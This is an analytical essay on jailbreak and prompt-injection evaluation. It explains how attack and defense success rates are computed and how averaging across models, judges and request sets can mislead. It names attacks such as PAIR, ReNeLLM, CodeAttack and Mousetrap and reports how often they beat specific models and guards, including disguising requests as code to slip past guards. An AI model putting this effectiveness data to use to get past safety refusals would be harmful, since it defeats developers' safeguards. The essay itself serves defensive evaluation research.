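# How averaging attack and defense success rates across models misleads safety comparisons

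## What attack and defense success rates count

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Researchers who design jailbreaks or defenses against them usually summarize their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded. Many papers then average the ASR across several models and rank attacks or defenses by that average.

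Suppose one hypothetical defense is a filter that screens what users type, and its developers report an average attack success rate of 12%. Another is a warning placed before every conversation, and its developers report 18%. The filter looks safer on these figures.

The filter's developers used 200 harmful requests that a model should refuse, and sent each request once to each of the three target models they attacked. The developers of the warning text used 100 other requests and gave the attack ten attempts at each, where an attempt is one response from the target model to one version of the request. They also ran the attack in five configurations of its settings and published the highest result. The teams used different judges to decide whether a response counted as a success. The filter's developers used a language model that checked the response for usable help, while the developers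 of the warning text used a list of typical refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a success. The teams also averaged their results over different panels of target models, with no model in common.

The 12% and 18% rates therefore don't show which defense is safer. The warning text faced more attempts, a better-tuned attack and a looser judge, so it could easily do better than the other defense if both were tested the same way. It could also do even worse by comparison if the models it was tested on happen to refuse almost everything without the warning.

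### From responses to a percentage

An exact definition of the ASR has to name the judge and the rule for combining attempts. For a test with n requests and k attempts at each, write Jᵢⱼ = 1 if the judge accepts attempt j at request i as a success, and Jᵢⱼ = 0 if not. Then

ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ C(Jᵢ₁, Jᵢ₂, …, Jᵢₖ)

The sum runs over the n requests. C is the combining rule, which turns the k verdicts on one request into a single number between 0 and 1.

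Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, describe several versions of C used in other papers. Some papers take the mean of the k verdicts. Others take the largest, so one success in k attempts is enough. Some apply this one-success rule to different variants of an attack instead of to repeated tries. Luo and Han count a request as a success if any variant succeeds on any try within a fixed budget of queries. An attack with more variants therefore gets fewer tries with each.

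Suppose the developers of the warning text collected 1,000 responses from one target model, ten for each of their 100 requests, and the judge accepted 30 responses, spread over 18 of the requests. The ASR would be 18% under the one-success rule and 3% under the mean rule. The two rules give the same ASR when there is only one attempt per request, as in the test of the filter.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, calls the term "attack success rate" misleading because the denominator counts requests, not attacks. Each request counts once, whether the attacker makes one attempt at it or hundreds. The formula in *TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks over several turns of conversation, has the same structure. It is the mean of one yes-or-no outcome per request, and a separate variable measures the effort put into each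 request.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a shared test from an industry and research consortium, is one exception. It divides the number of unsafe responses by the number of all responses, which equals the mean rule when every request has the same number of responses. This figure and a one-success ASR measure different quantities under the same name.

### Rates with and without the defense

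A defense success rate is usually 100% minus the ASR with the defense in place, so the filter's 12% becomes 88%. The name overstates the defense's effect, because the rate also counts refusals that the model would have made without the defense. Two other rates help separate the model's share from the defense's. The plain-request rate is the ASR when the tester sends the requests unaltered, with no attack and no added defense. The undefended rate is the ASR of the attack on the target model without the defense.

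Maple and colleagues measured the plain-request rate and the undefended rate on eight models with public weights: Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B, Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. In their October 2026 results, the plain-request rate was 11.08% and the undefended rate was 18.65%, so the rate without any attack was more than half the rate under attack. The attacks lowered the rate on Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, and Maple and colleagues could not yet determine why.

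*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request, on Vicuna-13B. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 69% of the time. SmoothLLM, a defense that queries the model with several slightly altered copies of the input, reduced the rate to 55%. A perplexity filter, which blocks improbable-looking text, left it at 69%. The filter would still have a "defense success rate" of 31%, even though the model resisted the same share of attacks without it.

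Papers compare the defended and undefended rates in different ways. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports the drop in percentage points, which would be 14 for the SmoothLLM result above. Luo and Han divide the drop by the undefended rate, which would give 20%. The same result could therefore be reported as a drop of 14 points, a reduction of 20%, or a defense success rate of 45%. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) states its theory in terms of a "Defense Success Probability", but its test results also include the undefended rates, so readers can calculate the difference.

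### Estimate and estimand

The main analogy in Chouldechova and colleagues' paper, which comes from medicine, helps show why two percentages are not comparable just because they share a name. In a hypothetical trial, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures accurately describe the patients in the trial, but a doctor who concludes that the new treatment saves more lives in general is making an inference. The doctor is using them to estimate the three-year survival rates that the whole patient population would have under each treatment, which cannot be observed. The quantity that a researcher wants a measured rate to estimate is called an estimand. Whether the new treatment is "superior" also depends on side effects and costs.

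Suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. Even a very large trial with a statistically significant difference would not show which treatment was better, because patients on the standard treatment would have had an extra year in which to die. Chouldechova and colleagues do not expect this mistake in any reasonable medical study, but they often find it in jailbreak research. One comparison, for instance, gave one attack 392 responses per request and the other attack only one response.

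More data reduces only the error that comes from chance. Researchers usually express this error as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, such as 95%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 75 successes on 150 requests, where the estimate is 50% and the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

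### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues name two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires the estimands (the quantities the rates are meant to measure) to be comparable, so that a difference between them would support the claim. Comparing two-year survival with three-year survival fails this condition. The second is measurement validity, which requires each measured rate to capture its estimand accurately. A trial would fail this condition if one hospital recorded deaths less carefully than the other.

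Before anyone can check either condition, the testers have to state what they want to measure. For this purpose Chouldechova and colleagues borrow the threat model from computer security. Theirs has three parts:

- a success criterion, which defines the responses that count as undesirable;
- a distribution of requests, meaning the population of harmful requests about which the test should support conclusions;
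- the attack conditions, such as what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and spend, and whether the attacker developed the attack on the target model itself or on another one.

In the actual test, the judge stands in for the success criterion and the list of requests stands in for the request distribution. The rule for combining attempts then completes the definition of the quantity being estimated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) concludes that a harm rate is not a property of a model. Changing the attack method, scoring rule, threat model or sampling changes the rate even though the model stays the same.

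A success criterion can be precise and still useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting every response that contains the word "hibiscus". Even when the criterion is sensible, the judge applying it may be unreliable. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, obtained a mean attack success rate of 96.0% or 2.7% for the same type of attack on three open-weight models, depending on the judge.

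We should be equally suspicious of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, which had reported plain-request rates from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B. Some of the requests were innocuous, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. The study had also reported that jailbreaks succeeded on more than 80% of its requests about political activities with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI's policy prohibited such uses. Of the ten requests in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that a helpful answer would clearly break the policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A high ASR on such a list is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

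The choice of prompts also affects what the success rates measure. Maple and colleagues tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept only those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. Among these, they preferred prompts that most models had handled safely. Human reviewers then picked 24 for each of 11 types of harm. This selection suits a jailbreak test, which needs requests that models usually refuse but can answer. The plain-request rate of 11.08% therefore applies to requests of this kind and should not be taken as the rate at which models comply with harmful requests in ordinary use.

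Comparing ASR across types of harm is even riskier. One category may contain the equivalent of a beginner's test and another a graduate exam, as Chouldechova and colleagues put it, so a difference in ASR may reflect only how hard the requests are. The comparison would be reasonable if the requests in both categories came from real use of a deployed system, but it would describe the system's behavior in that use rather than an absolute weakness.

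None of this applies to testing that only aims to show that a failure is possible. That is often the only aim of red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such "existence proof" work from their argument. It requires only one genuine harmful response, not a comparable rate. Kaur likewise treats a reproduced failure as a different kind of evidence from a rate, because it is evidence of whether the model can produce the output at all. If the failure is rare, even a very large test without failures provides little evidence on that question.

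### What shared test sets fixed and what they left open

The obvious remedy for incomparable tests is a shared test. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, surveyed earlier work on automated attacks and found at least nine different evaluation setups with little overlap. Their own test set has 510 requests, 110 of which include images, and comes with standard classifiers as judges. It also fixes the length of the target model's output at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), because they had found that length alone could change the ASR by up to 30%. They ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defenses, then ranked the attacks, and the models and defenses, by average ASR. JailbreakBench followed two months later with 100 harmful requests, a harmless counterpart for each, one judge (Llama-3-70B), and fixed system prompts and generation settings.

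Two papers that use the same test set and follow its rules have the same requests and judge, but papers that use different sets still differ. JailbreakBench, for instance, stops the output at 150 tokens by default. Researchers also often run only part of a test set to save computation, and Beyer and colleagues cite papers with as few as 40 or 50 requests. Papers often explain poorly, or not at all, how the requests were selected.

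The attack itself remained largely open, and in JailbreakBench this was deliberate. Chao and colleagues expected a good attacker to adapt to each defense, so they standardized neither the attacks nor their settings and accepted any threat model. They tested defended models in the simplest way, by reusing the prompts that each attack had found against the undefended model. As they point out, this gives only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR, because an attacker who knew of the defense might do better. Small implementation details also affect the ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran the automated attack GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several setups that a researcher might reasonably choose, and with a system prompt the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%.

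Chouldechova and colleagues go further and argue that ASRs can mislead even when the setup is standardized, because the same judge may err more often on one model's responses than on another's. They suspect this kind of error explains the length effect in HarmBench, because adding text to the end of a harmful answer should hardly make it harmless. A fixed test also loses its value for comparing two versions of a model if the developers trained the newer version on the test's requests.

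By the autumn of 2026, the field still had no common definition of success. Maple and colleagues note that some studies accept any response without an explicit refusal, others require a substantive attempt to answer, and others require a response that fulfills the harmful purpose. In some cases they could not reproduce the attack success rates from the original papers. Between versions 0.5 and 1.0 of their own test, the average increase in unsafe responses under attack fell from 19.8 to 7.57 percentage points. They warn against taking this as direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

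## Averages over models of unequal robustness

The filter in the earlier example had an average attack success rate of 12% over three target models. The rate could have been 12% on each model, or it could have been 1%, 2% and 33%, in which case a company running the third model would face nearly three times the published rate. Models differ widely in how well they resist attacks before anyone adds a defense, so an average over models depends heavily on which ones the testers chose and how they weighted them.

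### Three averages and their questions

Write ASRₘ for the attack success rate on model m. Every average over a panel of models then has the form

Average ASR = Σₘ wₘ × ASRₘ

where the weights wₘ add up to 1. Three choices of weights answer three different questions:

- **Equal weight per model.** With M models, each weight is 1/M. The result is the success rate to expect on a model picked at random from the panel.
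- **Pooled over all trials.** The weight of a model is its share of the trials in the experiment. The result is the share of all those trials that succeeded.
- **Weighted by use.** The weight of a model is the share of attacks that it receives in some real deployment. The result is the share of attacks that would succeed there.

The filter with rates of 1%, 2% and 33% has an equal-weight average of 12%. If the developers had run 200 trials on each of the first two models and 600 on the third, the pooled rate would be 20.4%. If a company deployed all three models and the first received 70% of the attacks, the second 20% and the third 10%, the use-weighted rate would be 4.4%. The filter and the models are the same in all three cases.

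The weights in the third case should be each model's share of attacks, not its share of ordinary traffic. Attackers who can choose between the company's models will probably prefer the third one, which moves the expected rate toward 33%.

When every model gets the same number of trials, the pooled and equal-weight averages are identical. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* ran 250 prompts on each of seven open-weight models in November 2026, so its pooled rate of 29.1% is also the equal-weight average. The models' individual rates range from 17.2% for Llama-3-8B to 62.0% for Mistral-7B, and without Mistral-7B the average would be 23.6%. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) pooled 849,321 scored responses from 33 models in each of their test conditions. A complete grid would have had 850,080 responses, so the two averages are nearly identical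 there too.

### How pooling can reverse a comparison

Pooling becomes dangerous when two defenses had different numbers of trials on each model. Suppose two teams each run 1,000 trials on the same two models, one weak and one strong, but divide the trials differently:

| | Weak model | Strong model | Pooled ASR | Equal-weight ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense X | 40% of 900 trials | 1% of 100 trials | 36.1% | 20.5% |
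| Defense Y | 50% of 100 trials | 2% of 900 trials | 6.8% | 26.0% |

Defense X has a lower attack success rate than Defense Y on both models. But its pooled rate is more than five times as high as Y's, because X's developers ran 90% of their trials on the weak model while Y's developers ran 90% on the strong one. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

If X has a lower rate than Y on every model, its average cannot be higher than Y's when both defenses get the same weights. The difference between the averages is Σₘ wₘ × (Xₘ − Yₘ), where Xₘ and Yₘ are the rates on model m, and no term in this sum is positive. With 90% of the weight on the weak model, X would average 36.1% and Y 45.2%. With 10% on the weak model, X would average 4.9% and Y 6.8%.

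Readers can easily create the paradox themselves by comparing pooled figures from two papers. If both papers give per-model rates and have models in common, readers can avoid it by comparing only the shared models and weighting them equally. No weighting would fix the comparison between the filter and the warning text in the earlier example, because they had no models in common.

### How the panel decides the ranking

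A shared panel with equal weights rules out Simpson's paradox, but the ranking can still depend on the choice of models. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, provide good data for checking this. They ran 11 attacks on five models with the same 200 HarmBench requests, the same judge (Llama Guard 4) and the same maximum of 100 responses per request. These are the final rates for five of the attacks, in percent:

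| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 79.5 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 78.5 | 60.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 92.0 | 89.5 | 38.5 | 16.0 | 72.5 | 61.7 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0 | 98.0 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 63.0 | 65.9 |
| CodeAttack | 95.5 | 96.0 | 89.5 | 83.5 | 89.0 | 90.7 |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |

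AutoDAN-Turbo has a slightly higher average than PAIR, but PAIR has the higher rate on three of the five models. AutoDAN-Turbo's lead comes from the two Llama models, where it is ahead by 12.5 and 15 points.

One way to test such a lead is to drop one model at a time and recompute the averages. Without Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN-Turbo falls to 54.1% and PAIR to 56.1%, which puts PAIR ahead. PAIR also leads without Llama-3.1-70B, with 57.4% to AutoDAN-Turbo's 54.8%. Dropping any of the other three models leaves AutoDAN-Turbo ahead. AutoDAN-Turbo's lead in this table therefore depends on including both Llama 3.1 models in the panel.

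Weighting each model equally favors families with many members. If we first average within each family (Llama 3.1, gpt-oss and GPT-4o) and then across the three families, PAIR leads AutoDAN-Turbo 63.8% to 63.5%. If we instead group the models by developer (Meta and OpenAI), AutoDAN-Turbo leads 66.5% to 63.5%. None of these groupings is obviously right.

Rainbow Teaming's average success rate of 65.9% is about five points above PAIR's, but Rainbow Teaming never succeeded on gpt-oss-120b, where PAIR succeeded on 30.5% of the requests. Someone who chose the attack with the higher average to test gpt-oss-120b's defenses would have concluded that the model was safe. Without gpt-oss-20b, where Rainbow Teaming has its largest lead, PAIR has the higher average, 65.8% to 64.3%.

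The zero also depends on how the attack was run. Rainbow Teaming uses a second language model to write its prompts, and when He and colleagues replaced that model (Qwen2.5-7B) with Mistral-7B, the rate on gpt-oss-120b rose to 22%. With the original attacker model and the requests from JailbreakBench, it was 47%, higher than PAIR's 36% in the same setting. Each entry in the table describes an attack run with one attacker model on one set of requests, so an average over five entries depends on those choices too.

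Newer models give an even clearer example. He and colleagues also tested attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using JailbreakBench requests, up to 20 responses per request and GPT-4o as the judge. The average success rate across the three models was 35.0% for TAP, which searches a tree of candidate prompts, and 35.3% for ReNeLLM. But the two attacks' rates differed by at least 19 points on every model. TAP had 50% against ReNeLLM's 31% on GPT-5, 12% against 54% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 43% against 21% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

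In the same tests, He and colleagues ran their own attack, ReCode, both whole and with one component removed. Removing the component that wraps the request in code lowered the average success rate over five models from 81% to 65%, so the component is important to the attack when judged by the average. But on Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing it raised the success rate from 46% to 57%.

### An interval across models

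One could ask whether Rainbow Teaming is stronger than PAIR on models in general, beyond the five in the table. A common approach is to take the difference between the two attacks on each model and treat the differences as a sample. Rainbow Teaming minus PAIR is +16.5, +23.5, +31.5, −30.5 and −15.5 points. The mean is 5.1 points and the standard deviation is 26.7. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is

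5.1 ± 2.776 × 26.7 / √5

or about −28 to +38 points. The factor 2.776 comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for how poorly five values pin down a standard deviation. On this calculation, either attack could be much stronger than the other on the average model.

The interval applies only if the panel is a sample from a wider population of models and we want the average over that population. If we only want to know which attack did better on these five models, the spread between models does not add uncertainty to the mean difference of 5.1 points. The remaining uncertainty comes from the requests, the random variation between runs and the judge. He and colleagues calculated intervals for this narrower question on two of the models by resampling the requests 2,000 times. We cannot infer from those intervals how the attacks would do on other models.

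Treating the panel as a sample is hard to justify here:

- He and colleagues picked the models by hand, and it is unclear what population they would represent. All five date from 2024 or 2025, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.
- The two Llama 3.1 models probably share much of their training, as do the two gpt-oss models. The panel therefore holds less information than five unrelated models would.
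- The method assumes that the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with five values.

When we average within each of the three families first, the differences are +20.0, +0.5 and −15.5 points. The mean shrinks to 1.7 points, and the interval widens to about −42 to +46.

I would not read much into the exact limits of either interval. They mainly show that a five-point lead means little when the differences between models are this large. By contrast, ReNeLLM leads CodeAttack on all five models, by an average of 8 points (95% interval about 3 to 13). Dropping any one model would not change the order, so here the average fairly summarizes the panel.

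### Thirty attacks on ten models

Averaging over more models reduces the influence of any single one, but the models can still differ in robustness. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns published jailbreak papers into working code. They ran 30 attacks on ten models with requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions, and GPT-4o judged all the responses. Each attack kept the settings from its original paper, so the number of attempts varied between attacks.

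The average success rate of the 30 attacks was 78.8% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 29.5% against GPT-5.1 and 9.13% against GPT-OSS-120B. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo was close to uniformly weak, with every attack succeeding on at least 50% of requests. Six attacks failed completely against GPT-5.1, but another succeeded on 94% of requests. Against GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks had a success rate of 0% and only five reached 20%, but Mousetrap succeeded on 82% of requests and RTS on 51.1%. These two attacks account for nearly half of the model's average, and the other 28 average about 5%.

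An attacker who has read the literature will use Mousetrap. The 9.13% average is a reasonable estimate of the success rate for someone who picks one of the 30 attacks at random, but real attackers are unlikely to do that.

The average also depends on the list of attacks. The 11 attacks in Fair ASR average 38.5% on the same model, about four times the figure in Jailbreak Foundry. The two papers also differ in requests, judge and number of attempts, so the list of attacks may explain only part of the gap. Reš and colleagues found a similar spread among their 22 attack types, from nearly harmless to almost always successful on undefended models. They warn that aggregate success rates "conflate defense quality with benchmark composition".

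Averages over models can also mislead about which kind of attack works best on a particular model. Fang and colleagues grouped attacks by how they search for a successful prompt. Refinement attacks, which revise their prompts using the target model's responses, had the highest mean success rate over all ten models, at 60.3%. On GPT-5.1, however, they reached 26.8%, while sampling attacks, which generate several candidates and keep the best, reached 50.9%. On GPT-4, refinement reached 71.5% and sampling 45.0%.

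Even the result for GPT-5.1 is less general than it sounds. Two of the five members of the sampling family are variants of one attack from a single paper, with success rates of 94% and 90%. The other three average about 23.5%, which is below the refinement family. The data are therefore good evidence that this one attack works very well on GPT-5.1, but weak evidence that sampling attacks in general do.

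Fang and colleagues also grouped the attacks by the format of the request. Formal formats, such as code or specifications, had the highest mean success rate over all models, at 66.0%. That mean is close to the 65.2% these formats averaged on GPT-5.1, but far above the 2.1% they averaged on GPT-OSS-120B.

### Headline averages in defense papers

Papers that propose defenses often report an average over models in the abstract or the main results. Two papers from 2025 include tables detailed enough to recompute that average.

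*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai et al., 2025) presents a defense that detects jailbreaks from a model's internal activity and then changes that activity to make a refusal more likely. According to the abstract, it reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The average covers nine attacks on five models: Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. The 45 rates in the paper's table average 2.6%, which would normally round to 3%.

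Mistral-7B accounts for almost three quarters of the attack success that remains with the defense in place. Its average success rate was still 9.6%, and one attack succeeded 36% of the time, while the other four models averaged 0.9%. The headline figure of 2% is therefore too low for Mistral-7B and too high for most of the others. The defense did lower the average by a wide margin on all five models, and the per-model rates are better evidence of this than the headline figure.

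The comparison between the older defenses in the same table is much less stable. SafeDecoding, which changes how the model chooses its next words, had an average ASR of 29%. In-Context Defense, which adds examples of refusals to the prompt, had 37%. SafeDecoding therefore looks better, but most of its advantage comes from the two Vicuna models:

| Model | No defense | SafeDecoding | In-Context Defense |
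|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 72% | 56% |
| Vicuna-7B | 69% | 10% | 55% |
| Vicuna-13B | 64% | 2% | 50% |
| Llama2-7B | 44% | 16% | 17% |
| Llama3-8B | 49% | 45% | 7% |

Without Vicuna-7B in the average, In-Context Defense would be ahead by 32.5% to 34.1%, and without Vicuna-13B by 33.8% to 36.1%. A developer who used Llama3-8B and chose SafeDecoding for its better average would get almost no protection. Zhang and colleagues point out that SafeDecoding did best on the Vicuna models and In-Context Defense on the Llama models.

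*SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn et al., 2025) tests a defense that extracts the likely intention behind a prompt and shows it to the model. The paper runs four attacks each on Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a January 2024 version of GPT-4. It reports an average ASR of 1%, "4 times better" than the 4% of the next best defense, Erase-and-check. Before rounding, the averages are 1.33% and 4.33%, a ratio of 3.25. Rounding to whole percentages has little effect on a rate of 50%, but at rates this low it can inflate a ratio by about a quarter.

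Four of the 12 combinations of model and attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% without a defense. No defense could improve on that, but all four count toward the average. Without them, the average ASR is 2.0% for SecurityLingua and 6.5% for Erase-and-check. Both averages are 50% higher than with all 12 combinations, though the ratio between them is the same. Evaluators can therefore lower a defense's average ASR simply by adding models that already refuse everything.

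The ranking of the other defenses again depends on one model. SmoothLLM's average of 7.3% was worse than Erase-and-check's only because of GPT-4, where SmoothLLM had 19.8% and Erase-and-check had 3.3%. SmoothLLM was better on Llama-2-7B (0% against 6.5%) and slightly better on GPT-3.5 Turbo (2.3% against 3.3%). On Llama-2-7B, it even did slightly better than SecurityLingua, which had 1.3%.

An average can also hide that a defense does nothing for one of the models, or possibly makes it worse. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tested paraphrasing, in which the model first rewrites the user's input to remove suspicious framing. The ASR fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. The average fell from 47.5% to 32.5%, a 15-point drop that neither model showed. The increase on Mistral-7B, from 10 to 12 successes in 20 prompts,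 could easily be chance. The judge was also a list of refusal phrases with known defects. Chance is less likely to explain the large gap between the two models' results, though a better judge might change it.

Newer models also show differences of this kind, though much smaller ones in one recent test. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. One defense it tested, Spotlighting, marks such material so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. With Spotlighting, the ASR fell from 11.1% to 8.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20.6% to 18.6% on Claude Sonnet 4 and from 23.2% to 22.1% on DeepSeek V3.1, but rose slightly from 17.4% to 17.5% on Kimi K2.5. The average drop over the four models is 1.5 percentage points, half the drop on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

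### When an average is a reasonable summary

One good reason to report averages is that a fixed panel of models treats every method alike. If a benchmark runs all defenses on the same models with the same requests, a defense that is better on every model will have the better average. But a method with the better average may not be better on every model, as the results for AutoDAN-Turbo and PAIR on such a panel show. A fixed panel makes two averages comparable, but it does not show which method would do better on a model outside the panel.

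Averaging also reduces noise. Twenty prompts are too few to estimate one model's success rate precisely, so a team that can run only 20 per model will learn more by combining results from several models. This works well if the defense has about the same effect on all of them. Otherwise, the average is precise but may not describe any of the models. Hierarchical models, a statistical method covered in a later section, offer a compromise between averaging across models and estimating each one separately.

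The case for a weighted average is strongest when we know how use is divided among the models. Suppose a company runs GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4o receives 80% of the attacks. With the rates in Fair ASR, AutoDAN-Turbo would succeed on 76.4% of the requests and PAIR on 78.7%, so PAIR would be the greater threat. The weighted average is the right measure for this company, and the ranking from the five-model average would be wrong.

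In practice the mix is rarely known. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, averaged their results over different attack conditions "to simulate real-world scenarios". They sensibly kept their three models separate, but they had no data on how often each kind of attack occurs in the real world. Without such data, an average reflects the testers' choice of attacks and cannot represent real conditions.

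A company that doesn't know how attacks are divided among its models can still calculate the split at which a different attack becomes the greater threat. With GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN-Turbo becomes the greater threat once Llama-3.1-8B receives more than about 32% of the attacks. If the company is confident that the true share is well below that, it doesn't need a better estimate.

Finally, averages make large sets of results easier to take in. Fang and colleagues' results fill 300 cells, and Reš and colleagues compared defenses on 726 combinations of model and attack. That many numbers need some kind of summary, but the choice of summary can change whether a defense looks helpful or harmful. Reš and colleagues scored responses from 0 (no help) to 10 (full compliance). Two older defenses, RA-LLM and Goal Prioritization, lowered the mean score from 6.65 to 5.52 and 5.98, respectively,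 but raised the share of serious failures (scores of 8 or more) from 49.8% to 52.7% and 54.8%.

Reš and colleagues also counted wins. On a score that combined safety with usefulness on harmless questions, their own defense was the best of four in 73.4% of the combinations, and it won most of the attack conditions on 27 of the 33 models. Unlike an average, a count like this shows whether an advantage is widespread. But it ignores the size of the advantage, so a defense could win most combinations narrowly and lose the rest badly.

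When a study tests only a few models, there is little excuse for reporting only the average across them. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests its defense mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and reports a separate average over seven attacks for each model. This takes three numbers instead of one, and readers can apply their own weights or drop a model to see whether the ranking changes.

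## What a defense adds to a model's own refusals

Even separate figures for each model do not show how much of a low attack success rate is due to the defense. Dang and colleagues also measured the share of attacks that several models outside their main three resisted with and without TERM. Llama-3.2-3B resisted 95.0% of the attacks without TERM and 95.6% with it, while Qwen3-1.7B resisted 44.6% without it and 87.0% with it. TERM therefore added 0.6 percentage points on Llama-3.2-3B and 42.4 on Qwen3-1.7B, but the defended rates alone make it seem to work better on Llama-3.2-3B.

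The effect of a defense is therefore a difference between two rates. If p₀ is the undefended rate and p₁ is the ASR with the defense in place, then

Effect = p₀ − p₁

Both rates have to come from the same model, attack and requests, with the same judge and number of attempts.

### Refusals by the guard and by the model

Counting the requests a defense blocks does not replace this comparison. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested guards, which are separate models that screen each request before it reaches the target model. A flagged request gets a fixed refusal message, so testers can tell the guard's refusals from the target model's by matching the text.

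Llama Guard 3, one of the guards, blocked 81 of 100 harmful requests in August 2026. Adding it to Pixtral-12B cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 45% to 9%. Adding it to InternVL3-8B left the ASR at 5%, even though the guard produced 84% of the refusals in that test, because InternVL3-8B refuses nearly all of these requests without a guard.

The guard's share of the refusals also depends on the input testers give it. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues disguised the requests as code or formal logic, another guard, WildGuard, produced 41% to 45% of the refusals and lowered the ASR by 9 to 20 points. When they gave WildGuard the original requests, which no guard in a real deployment could access, its share rose to 99% and the ASR fell by 38 to 59 points. A before-and-after comparison is only useful if the defense gets the same input it would get in deployment.

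### One defense on four scales

Consider a hypothetical defense that lowers the ASR from 80% to 40% on model A and from 4% to 1% on model B. There are at least four ways to say how well it did:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with the defense (p₁) | 40% | 1% |
| Fall in percentage points (p₀ − p₁) | 40 | 3 |
| Relative fall ((p₀ − p₁) / p₀) | 50% | 75% |
| Odds ratio | 0.17 | 0.24 |

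The odds of attack success are p / (1 − p), or successes per failure. On model A, the defense lowers them from 4 (80 to 20) to 0.67 (40 to 60). The odds ratio, which is the new odds divided by the old, is 0.17, and a lower ratio means a stronger effect. The defense therefore reduced attack success more on model A in percentage points and in odds, but more on model B in relative terms.

Averaging the two models makes this worse. The average ASR falls from 42% to 20.5%, and model A supplies 93% of that fall (40 of the 43 points). The average itself falls by 51%, but the average of the two relative falls is 62.5%. They differ because the first figure weights each model by its undefended rate:

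(80 × 50% + 4 × 75%) / 84 = 51%

A paper that reports an average reduction in percent should say which of the two it means. The odds ratio calculated from the average rates is 0.36, a weaker effect than the defense had on either model. This is a general property of odds ratios, so analysts should calculate them for each model and not from averaged rates.

Which scale to use depends on the decision. A company that will release a system only if its ASR is below some limit needs only the ASR with the defense. The fall in percentage points is better for deciding where to install a defense that costs the same on every model. Out of 1,000 attacks on each model, the defense would prevent 400 successes on model A but only 30 on model B.

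The relative fall better reflects the change in the attacker's effort. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the defense would double the average number of attempts per success on model A, from 1.25 to 2.5, and quadruple it on model B, from 25 to 100.

But relative changes depend on whether we count attacks that succeed or attacks that fail. Model B had the larger relative change in ASR, but it has the smaller one in defense success rate, which rises by only about 3%, from 96% to 99%, while model A's triples from 20% to 60%. The odds ratio avoids this problem, since counting failures instead of successes simply gives its reciprocal. It also suits statistical models that combine many requests and target models, because the predicted rates stay between 0% and 100%. Its main drawback is that people misread it. Model A's odds ratio of 0.17 can be mistaken for an 83% fall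 in ASR, when the ASR actually fell by 50%, from 80% to 40%.

### Floor and ceiling effects

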